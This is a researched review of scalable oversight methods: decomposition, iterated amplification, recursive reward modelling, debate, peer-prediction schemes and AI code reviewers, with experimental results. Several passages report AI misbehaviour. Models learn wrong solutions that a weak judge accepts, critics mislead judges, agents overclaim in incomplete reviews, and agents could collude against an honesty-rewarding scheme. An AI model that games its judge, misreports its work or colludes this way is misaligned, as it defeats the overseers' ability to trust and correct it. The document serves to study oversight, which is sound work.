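The evidence for regular practice is indirect. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training where that was impractical. Shen and Tamkin's results fit this advice, because the programmers who had to work through their own errors learned more. But their quiz tested knowledge of a library, so a good score doesn't show that a tired programmer would reject an agent's bad plan.

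### From checking to steering

Nearly all of these experiments test how well people check a machine's answers. A person sees the machine's answer to a question with a known right answer, then makes the final decision. Someone who steers a machine, by contrast, often has to choose long before anyone can tell how things will turn out.

Automation bias probably also affects people who choose between options an agent presents. If an agent asks which of two designs to pursue and recommends the first, a person is likely to defer to it as they would to a diagnostic aid. Tiredness should affect these choices too, and so should lost skills, because a person who no longer understands the work will find it harder to see what each option involves.

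The formula for when a person improves on the machine applies less well to questions about values, because it counts errors against a right answer and these questions don't have one. Even when one option is better, the person who chose may never find out. A doctor sometimes learns what a patient had, but someone who picks one research direction rarely sees what the other would have produced, and so gets little practice at judging when to trust the machine's recommendation.

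Centaur chess comes closer to steering. People helped most by choosing the opening and the general plan, much as Alpöge and Sumner seem to have helped most at the start of a line of work. Even that help became hard to detect as engines improved. But the rules of chess fix the goal, so players never have to decide what it should be.

Researchers could test steering directly by giving the same agent the same problem many times. They would randomly assign each run to an expert, a novice, or an automatic message that says only "keep going" every few hours. Judges would then compare the results without knowing how each run was steered. This would be expensive, and it would work only for problems where the judges can tell a good result from a bad one.

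## Can the work be divided into pieces that a person can judge?

In most of the experiments on human-AI teams, one person judged one whole answer. When an answer is too large or difficult to judge as a whole, an overseer can split the question into smaller ones, judge the answer to each, and then combine the answers. Researchers call this decomposition, and several methods of scalable oversight depend on it.

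*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. A snap judgement could be badly wrong, and it would take about ten years to find out how a design performs. But a person can ask which passengers each design would serve badly, how often trains would be late, and what comparable projects have cost. Each of these questions splits into smaller ones. Whoever combines the answers must also decide how much disruption the city should accept for better service, which is a question about values.

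### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, iterated amplification. It is meant for tasks on which nobody can directly provide a training signal, the scores or labels from which a model learns which behaviour to repeat. One cycle works like this:

1. A person receives a question and puts several subquestions to copies of a model.
2. The person uses the copies' answers to answer the original question.
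3. The developers train the model to give the person's final answer straight away, without the subquestions.
4. The person starts again with new questions and the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so the person effectively works alone, and the model learns to copy their answers to easy questions. The person can then use the model's answers to answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer in turn. The model can keep learning as long as the person and several copies of the model together do better than one copy alone. No one could answer enough questions to train a model this way, so a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and does most of the splitting and combining.

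Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles. In one of them, a rule σ sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to say where item x ends up after many applications of the rule. The question splits in half:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

To apply the rule 40 times, one copy of the model works out where x ends up after 20 applications, and another works out where that result ends up after 20 more. Once the model can handle two or three applications, it can learn to handle four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

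The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program, not a person, produced the demonstrations, and Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

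The finished model also answers in one go, without giving the pieces, and it may use a method quite unlike the person's. An overseer who doubts an answer therefore has to split the question again. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a person, helped by the current model, also inspects the model during training.

### A tree of people

In 2016 Paul Christiano described an ideal version of this process. In this version, a person has a machine that answers every question exactly as that same person would if they also had such a machine. The person is then consulting a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

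If such a tree has five levels below the top and each copy of the person above the bottom level asks ten questions, the tree contains 111,111 copies. The copy at the top reads only ten answers. No copy needs to understand the whole, but every judgement is one the person would make.

It is unclear whether this would produce answers as good as those of one person who studied the question for years. Some sceptics expect HCH to fail in the ways bureaucracies do. Christiano and colleagues point out that copies of a model trained only to solve the problem in front of them have no office politics or conflicting preferences. That removes some of the usual problems of large organisations, but people with the same goals can still misunderstand one another.

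### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to judging results. It starts from the usual training on human ratings, in which a second model, the reward model, predicts the scores people would give. In recursive reward modelling, a person trains an agent on a simple task, uses it to help judge a more capable agent's work on a harder task, and repeats this with still harder tasks.

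Suppose the harder task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so a person first trains assistant agents on the smaller tasks of summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. The person then scores each draft with the assistants' help.

Leike and colleagues consider this a form of iterated amplification. Christiano and colleagues, however, trained their model to imitate an answer that somebody had put together. Here the person only has to recognise a good result, and the agent may find a way of producing it that no person would have thought of. But an agent that learns to score highly can also exploit whatever the scoring leaves out. For example, if no assistant checks for plagiarism, the agent could copy a good novel.

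Leike and colleagues therefore want the list of things to check to be exhaustive, and suggest that one agent propose the list while another looks for omissions. They expect the person to do a smaller share of the work with each round. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) describes recursive reward modelling as removing people entirely after the first round, though Leike and colleagues have the person give feedback in every round. The 2025 paper also argues that people can't split complex tasks well enough, and proposes training a strong AI to do it.

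### How errors add up

Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate from one round to the next. Simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose an answer depends on 100 sub-answers, each of which is right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the whole. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole is right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now suppose three people answer each subquestion and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong:

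3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The whole is then right about 97% of the time, because 0.9997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97. Tripling the work cuts the failure rate from 63% to about 3%.

An early test with the language model GPT-3 shows that splitting a problem into steps helps, but that errors accumulate. EleutherAI's *Factored cognition* reports that, on the simplest nested arithmetic problems, GPT-3 was right 66% of the time when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. With two more levels of nesting, its accuracy fell to 17% in steps and under 2% directly.

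Voting can take this much further. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), models worked on a task split into the smallest possible steps. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) explains that the models voted on each step until one answer led by a set number of votes. If every vote is independent and right 99% of the time, requiring a four-vote lead allows about one error in 96 million steps. The task was a long version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, so every step had a definite right answer.

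All of this depends on people making their mistakes independently. If all three have read the same misleading textbook, they will give the same wrong answer, and the whole task will again come out right only 37% of the time. The million-step system discarded outputs whose form suggested such shared errors, but an output with such an error can also look normal.

Models share many mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested people and AI models on safety-related questions, such as whether an AI was being deceptive. The errors of two models from different companies correlated at 0.60, while the errors of people and models correlated at 0.41.

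At a correlation of 0.60, two answers that each fail 1% of the time fail together about 0.6% of the time. A majority of three is wrong whenever two of its members are wrong, so it would fail at least 0.6% of the time, and the 100-part answer would be right at most 55% of the time. This is only an illustration, because Shi and colleagues chose hard questions that the models often got wrong, and easier subquestions might produce different correlations. But it suggests that adding a person to a panel of models can help more than adding another model, if the person is about as accurate.

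### Ought's experiments

The research organisation Ought tested whether people can divide up thinking in this way, an idea it called factored cognition. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a 2018 experiment in which 103 programmers worked on 40 mathematical programming problems in ten-minute turns. Each programmer saw only the notes and code that earlier programmers had left. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

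The players spent 48 hours in total and solved four problems. One chain reached 41 people with a single wrong line of code still in place, because nobody could find it in ten minutes. A participant recalled sometimes spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. Players made progress most easily when an earlier player had set out a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

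The experiment didn't rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and the players had little practice at dividing problems. Many of the 40 problems received only a few turns.

Ought (2020) then tried dividing the judging of an argument among several people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert chose quotations to rebut them. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges thought any step was likely to be invalid, the claim failed.

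Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, this procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones. But Ought chose the passing marks after seeing the results, to keep false acceptances low. With different passing marks, the share of accepted claims that were true fell from 91% to 60%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

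Rejecting a claim because it fails one check stops false claims but also many true ones. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person carries out small checks on a model's claim. The paper describes the errors by how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose these rates are 50% and 10%, the errors are independent, and a claim must pass ten checks. A false claim then passes all ten at most about 0.6% of the time. But if every mistake the person makes on a true claim leads to its rejection, a true claim passes all ten only 35% of the time.

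### Splitting tasks with current models

People divided up the work in Ought's experiments, but more recent experiments have left this to models. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini divide questions on which its confidence was low into an average of about nine subtasks each. The model answered most of the subtasks itself, sent the 20% or so on which its confidence was lowest to people, and then combined all the results into a final answer.

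Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that required searching for facts. It didn't change on questions about deception and fell by almost 42 points on graduate-level science questions, a subject in which the participants were not experts. These figures are rough because the test used only 122 questions from eight datasets.

In the deception questions, people had to decide whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. Dividing the work failed here because the model split up the topic of the conversation, producing subtasks on gardening advice, for example, but none on the AI's behavior. Someone could have answered every subtask correctly without learning anything about deception.

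Shi and colleagues tried to fix this by having the model state the overall aim and explain how each subtask related to it. People's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall, but it fell from 36% to 22% on questions that the assisting model got wrong when it worked alone. People also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans made by AI agents (85% instead of 90%). Shi and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the assistance, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

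One likely reason is that the model had already filled in most of the answers. In a set of questions about different cultures, it supplied 96% of the answers and left the person nothing to answer in 86.5% of sessions. Participants were supposed to do part of the work themselves but mostly reviewed the model's answers, which exposed them to the automation bias that decomposition might have helped them avoid.

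Agents also divide work among themselves. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared two groups of 600 runs in which agents reviewed a set of files. Agents had to use subagents in one group and work alone in the other. Subagents raised the average share of files opened from 87% to 97%, but when a review was incomplete, the agent's report of it was still misleading. An overseer who read only the report would have received a more complete review but would have been no more able to tell what was missing.

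### Rewarding steps as well as outcomes

A person can also judge a model's solution step by step. Training a model on these judgements is called process supervision, while outcome supervision uses only the final result. The two differ when a bad method gives a correct answer. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. Only outcome supervision would reward this solution.

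In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared supervising steps with supervising outcomes in mathematics. People marked the individual steps of many solutions, and a reward model learned to predict their marks. The researchers then used this model to choose the best of many attempts at each problem. Longterm Wiki gives its accuracy as 78.2%, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on outcomes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) cites the work as evidence that supervising steps can outperform supervising outcomes alone in mathematical reasoning.

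Mathematics suits this method because each step is usually either valid or invalid, given the steps before it. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, note that the evidence for rewarding steps still comes mainly from mathematics and code, and that open-ended agent work often has no labels for its steps. For example, it can be hard to judge whether an hour spent reading documents was a good step before seeing what the agent did with them.

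Models can now judge some steps nearly as well as people. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tested this on agents that operate a computer. The best model judge identified which subgoal an agent was working on 97.0% of the time, compared with 98.4% for people, and came within 3.3 percentage points of people in judging whether a subgoal was complete. Models had more trouble judging whether a task was feasible, perhaps because it is often hard to tell an impossible task from one that nobody has found a way to do yet. More reasoning seemed to make them overestimate feasibility.

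So people may soon have little to add to routine judgements about individual steps. They may still be needed to judge whether a series of sensible steps leads to a worthwhile result, but that means judging the work as a whole.

### Does every hard question split into easy ones?

Iterated amplification doesn't require splitting a hard question into easy ones all at once, because even a slight improvement in each cycle gives the next model something to learn. Bowkis and colleagues similarly consider dividing a task useful whenever each piece is easier to judge than the whole.

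Dividing the work can stop helping before the pieces are easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues consider a safety assessment of a new AI agent. Somebody has to decide how much evidence an experiment on a different model provides about whether the new agent is secretly working against its developers. That decision is a small piece of the assessment, but experts may disagree about it, and a mistake could invalidate the whole assessment.

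A formal proof is the best case, because it splits into steps that a program can check without judgement. But somebody has to find the proof first. In Sumner's run on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, the creative steps came from subagents that departed from their instructions. People may often discover the right way to split a question only when they have almost answered it.

Tacit knowledge, which people use but can't put into words, is another obstacle. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is in danger without being able to name the signs, and so couldn't write subquestions about them. Ought found a similar problem with a film review in which one paragraph describes the indignities a character suffers. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but a reader can't tell much about whether the film is good from any single sentence.

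Christiano and colleagues' partial reply is that the finished model may learn to treat the problem as a whole. This could preserve the model's ability, but a person would again have an answer they can't break into parts. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the experts by field instead of splitting the task. A heart specialist who can't identify a rare disease may still be sure that it isn't a heart disease, and a model can learn from many such exclusions.

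Pieces can also mislead when read out of context. One of Ought's false claims was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which seems to support the claim, but the full review makes clear that they are older and that one is a college graduate. That evidence was scattered through the review, so a short quotation couldn't correct the impression.

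Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a way to restore some context. A person can send follow-up questions to the same helper, who remembers the earlier exchange, and can refer other helpers to that helper. This should clear up misunderstandings that somebody notices. But a judge who has no reason to doubt the word "kids" won't ask about it, and each exchange adds back some of the reading that splitting the work was supposed to save.

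The whole can be wrong even if every piece is right. In the transit example, one person might estimate the cost of a bus line with a bus every 20 minutes, while another rates its usefulness with a bus every five minutes. Both could be right about the service they had in mind, but the city would be making its decision using the cost of the less frequent service and the usefulness of the more frequent one.

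Ought's judges missed a subtler gap. The main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history, not its politics. The opposing expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and no quotation showed what was missing.

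Ought proposed letting critics explain their objections in their own words and making each step simpler, but had not yet tested either change. A person could also judge separately whether the pieces fit together, for example by checking whether the cost and usefulness estimates describe the same bus line. This works if any gap between the pieces is small enough for one person to see. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers, gives one of them a reason to look for such gaps, but some arguments are too complicated for either system to show where they fail.

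## Can machines that argue or criticise help a person judge?

In a debate, two AI systems argue before a less capable judge, who picks the winner. Training then rewards the winner and penalises the loser. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI on questions that people can't judge unaided.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge who asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

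The judge hears only one of many lines of argument. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch two professionals finish the game and then count the score. The comparison depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say only experiments can confirm for any particular setting.

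### Finding one wrong step in a million

Debate helps a judge most when the answer comes from a long calculation. Suppose a rule turns each number in a sequence into the next. Alice claims to know the number after 1,048,576 steps, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge has time to apply the rule for one step, but not for all of them.

The judge asks Alice for the number at the midpoint, after 524,288 steps. If that number is wrong, Alice made a mistake in the first half, and if it is right, the mistake is in the second half. Bob says which half to look at, and the judge asks Alice for the midpoint of that half. Each round halves the disputed stretch, and 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, so after 20 rounds only one step is left. The judge applies the rule to that step and sees who is right.

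In an eight-step version, each step multiplies the previous number by 3 and keeps the last two digits, starting from 1. Alice claims that the final result is 51. When asked for the number after four steps, she says 81, which Bob accepts. She then gives 39 for step six, which Bob rejects, and 43 for step five, which he accepts. They now disagree only about the step from 43 to 39. Three times 43 is 129, so Alice should have said 29. The judge can find this error with one multiplication, without knowing that the correct final result is 61.

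To choose the correct half each time, Bob has to know the right number at every midpoint, so he generally has to do the whole calculation first. The method also fails if the steps involve chance, because two honest machines could then get different numbers.

### The result for perfect players

Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate using complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program H, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q.

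A single adviser can help by offering a piece of evidence x for the judge to check. The answer to q is yes if

there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts.

Questions of this kind make up the class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the condition becomes

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes finding the best move in a game with a limited number of turns, and counting the primes below a number with hundreds of digits. Computer scientists generally believe that it is much larger than NP.

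The theorem assumes that the judge never misapplies H and that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. In their experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier, which had no other input. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

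### Flaws that nobody can locate

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judges, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make only true claims that together suggested something false, much like the gap that Ought's judges missed in the film review. The new rules let an honest debater focus the debate on whether the claims supported the conclusion.

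The researchers had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a few flawed steps, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows where the flaws are. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits that its makers built by multiplying two large primes. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it is prime picks some number X and makes two claims:

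1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater can prove by other means that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the dishonest debater's claims must be false. But reliably knowing which one to attack would amount to factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

Checking steps at random doesn't help much when a single mistake can make the conclusion false. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 of them will find the mistake 2% of the time. The rest of the time, the argument will look the same as a correct one. Random checks work better when the conclusion can still be true despite a few mistakes. If it is false only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, 20 checks will find a mistake in a false argument about 88% of the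 time.

People could build obfuscated arguments without any special skill. They picked a plausible claim that would support their answer but had about an even chance of being true even if the answer was wrong, then defended that claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, they were either defending something true or had made so many false assumptions that they could support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or robust enough to avoid this problem. The problem also affects iterated amplification, which splits questions in a similar way.

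### Writing the whole argument out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid obfuscation by making one debater write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. The other debater reads it all and points to a step that looks wrong, and people judge only that step. An honest debater needs little more computing than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

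For example, a researcher asks Alice to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude any study with a clear flaw, but deciding what counts as one takes judgement. Alice leaves one study out and predicts that 75% of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

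This works only if there is a complete argument that Alice could write out and people could check. The debaters must also be good at predicting human judgement, and small changes in people's answers must not change the result much. A number K measures how sensitive the result is to these changes. If K is 1, shifting the probabilities of people's answers by up to one percentage point shifts the probability of the final result by at most one point.

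The number of human judgements is fixed but large. With K = 1, the published protocol settles a dispute by asking people the same question about 20 million times, because it has to measure their opinion to within a sixth of a percentage point. The formula was presumably chosen to make the proof work, and a few hundred answers would measure opinion to within five percentage points. But a looser test would also let larger errors through, and these could add up over a long argument.

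### Making the prover show where the doubt is mistaken

Writing everything out takes a lot of work. For a large change to a program, it would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to splitting a claim into smaller ones, but no longer requires Bob to find the false one. Instead, Bob gives each smaller claim a probability. Alice must then pick one claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim alone. Bob wins if neither of them can locate a flaw.

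In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give both of the dishonest claims low probabilities. Alice can't factor the number either, so she can't reliably show that one of the probabilities is wrong. An honest Bob can win on average against arguments like this without much more computing power than Alice.

A drawback is that some correct arguments lose too. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must hold, and each is 99.9% likely to be right. The conclusion is then about 90% likely. If Bob puts each step at 99% instead, the conclusion drops to about 37%, and Alice may be unable to show that any one of his estimates is wrong. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. A programmer could make the case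 for a piece of code more stable by supplying many overlapping tests, so that no single test is decisive.

Rejecting a true claim is usually the safer mistake for an overseer, who loses a useful answer but doesn't act on a false one. An overseer can also reasonably distrust an argument that needs human judgement to be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. But AI safety assessments may often depend on long chains of uncertain judgements, and the protocol would then reject many of these assessments, right or wrong.

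The protocol's history shows how hard it can be to find a flaw in a long argument. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how the paper defined stability. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

### Testing judges who don't know the answer

Theoretical work on debate models the judge as a polynomial-time program, so researchers also test debate with human judges. They need questions whose answers they know but the judges don't. One way to get them is sandwiching, in which the AI is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than the experts who can check the result. The non-experts work with the AI, and the researchers measure how close the non-experts' answers come to the experts'.

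Anthropic's first test of this kind, in 2022, used exam questions from many subjects and questions about long texts that people had little time to read. People who simply chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the assistant alone. Sandwiching can't directly test supervision of an AI that surpasses every expert, because nobody could mark the answers.

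Most early debate experiments hid a text from the judge to create a gap in knowledge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that debate did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy in the first trials, which had only one or two turns of argument.

Longer debates did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), in which Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consultancy. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. When the experts were more skilled, judges were more accurate after debate and less accurate after consultancy. This is encouraging for debate, because AI systems will probably become better at arguing.

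In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question. Later that year, a team at Google DeepMind led by Zachary Kenton tried a wider range of tasks with AI judges. When the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

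Hiding a text from the judge is an imperfect way to imitate a gap in expertise. The judge will understand the decisive sentence of a story as soon as a debater quotes it, but a specialist in number theory can't pass on years of training so easily.

### Newer trials with people

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without using hidden texts. They asked people about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Claude Opus 4.5 then argued both sides, with three turns per side and at most 100 words per turn. The experiments produced 507 human judgements.

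Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Debate therefore helped people correct their mistakes, but their final accuracy was only 7.6 percentage points better than a coin toss, which would be a poor basis for approving anything important.

Combining judges' votes after the debate helped more than having the judges discuss it with one another, which barely changed their accuracy. Groups reached 65.3% accuracy when confident votes counted for more. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judges were that confident. An overseer could act on their verdicts and send the other cases to someone better qualified.

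AI judges gave mixed results. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When several copies of one model discussed a case, outnumbered copies gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Carro and colleagues therefore doubt that AI judges can simply replace people.

People are also vulnerable to rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Given the same evidence, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers gave one side a rhetorical advantage, such as extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies or heavy use of a first impression. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points,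 whether or not it was right.

Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an arbitrary trick would probably have had less effect. This makes the result only slightly less worrying, because training also selects for whatever sways the judge. They also manipulated only one side at a time. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel out, but the judges would be reading two misleading arguments.

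### Critics in training and stronger opponents

Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge, a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the debate version, the model also played a critic that attacked the solutions. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with the critic than without it, when the model gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

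These gains depended on a word limit. Without one, the critic's critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for criticism that needed explaining. In a similar experiment by another team, the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, looked at how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability. They measured ability in Elo points, the system that chess uses to rank players. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect about 91% of the points. The researchers modelled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They estimated how often this would succeed across a gap of 400 points in four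 games:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the system being overseen is stronger. Part of debate's lead may come from its format, because a judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing. A method that fails about half the time across a gap of this size could not be the only safeguard.

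### Rewarding honest work that nobody can check

Economists have long studied how to get honest work from people who know more than their employers. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply this research to AI agents whose abilities and aims are unknown. One approach is to score each agent's report by how well it predicts another agent's report.

Suppose two agents each run a different test on a program that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. If it is sound, both tests pass. If it is faulty, exactly one test fails, and it is equally likely to be either. An agent whose test passed should think the other's passed with probability 2/3, and an agent whose test failed can be certain that the other's passed. The standard formula for scoring such predictions gives each agent these rewards:

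| Agent's report | Other agent reports a pass | Other agent reports a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Failure | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent whose test passed expects a reward of 5/9 for reporting the pass and 1/3 for lying. An agent whose test failed gets 1 for honesty and 7/9 for lying. Honesty brings the larger reward in both cases, even though nobody has checked the program. If an agent has some other reason to want the program approved, the designer can increase the rewards until honesty is again the better choice.

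The designer has to know what each agent expects of the other, and the agents must not collude. Honest agents average 2/3 under this scheme, but two agents that agreed to always report a pass would get 7/9 each. Either could then do better by breaking the agreement, which may be enough to keep unrelated agents honest. Two copies of one model might still behave alike without agreeing to.

Bergemann and colleagues also show how a weak monitor could correct a stronger agent. Suppose the agent sets the temperature of a reactor, on a scale where the right setting θ is somewhere between 0 and 1. Only the agent can work out θ, but it prefers a setting that is too high by an amount b. The monitor doesn't know θ, but has learned b, perhaps by reading the agent's reasoning. It charges the agent 2c for each unit of temperature, where c is its report of b. The agent then chooses the temperature a that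 maximises

−(a − θ − b)² − 2ca

which is a = θ + b − c. If the monitor reports b correctly, the agent picks exactly θ. For example, if the right setting is 0.3 and the agent prefers 0.4, a charge of 0.2 per unit brings it back to 0.3.

A monitor with a bias of its own could misreport b to get the temperature it prefers. To prevent this, Bergemann and colleagues also let the agent choose either of two extreme settings, with rewards that make these attractive only when the monitor's report is wrong. A monitor that dislikes extremes will then report the truth. In theory this works even if nobody knows the monitor's exact bias, as long as the bias is within a known limit.

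The scheme assumes that the monitor knows b exactly. If the monitor mistakenly underestimated b by 0.05, the agent would choose an extreme temperature about 5% of the time, which could be disastrous in a real reactor. The model is deliberately simple, and for now it is useful for showing that a supervisor who can't judge a piece of work may still be able to correct the motives behind it.

### AI critics in everyday use

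Programmers already work with AI critics. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes the one OpenAI uses for code review. It reads every proposed change to the company's internal code and comments on possible faults. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive.

A critic that reports every possible fault wastes its users' time, so OpenAI weighs the harm a comment might prevent against the effort of checking it and the damage a false alarm could do. If comments take ten minutes each to check and half of them are right, each correct comment has to save more than 20 minutes on average, before counting any damage from false alarms. OpenAI's code reviewer became more accurate with further training and when it could read all the surrounding code and run tools.

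A positive reaction doesn't prove that a comment was right. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to grade the comments, but they found it hard to judge code they hadn't written and didn't maintain. Trębacz had the same trouble with familiar code, and more than once dismissed a comment, then found after an hour's work that it was correct. Reactions also provide little information about the faults the reviewer missed, which the company has to track separately.

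Some developers now treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code is safe, a case of automation bias. Trębacz says the problem isn't yet prominent, judging by how often known issues go unfixed. When the same model writes and reviews code, it may also overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes, or learn to write code that its reviewer accepts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that such checking can make more work look verified while errors become more correlated.

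Using machines to check other machines' work may soon be hard to avoid. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who wrote that staff now have "really no choice but to ask another" copy of the model to read what the first one produced. But they also report no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols, such as debate, in production. Companies may use methods they haven't described, but the public evidence for debate still comes from theory and experiments.

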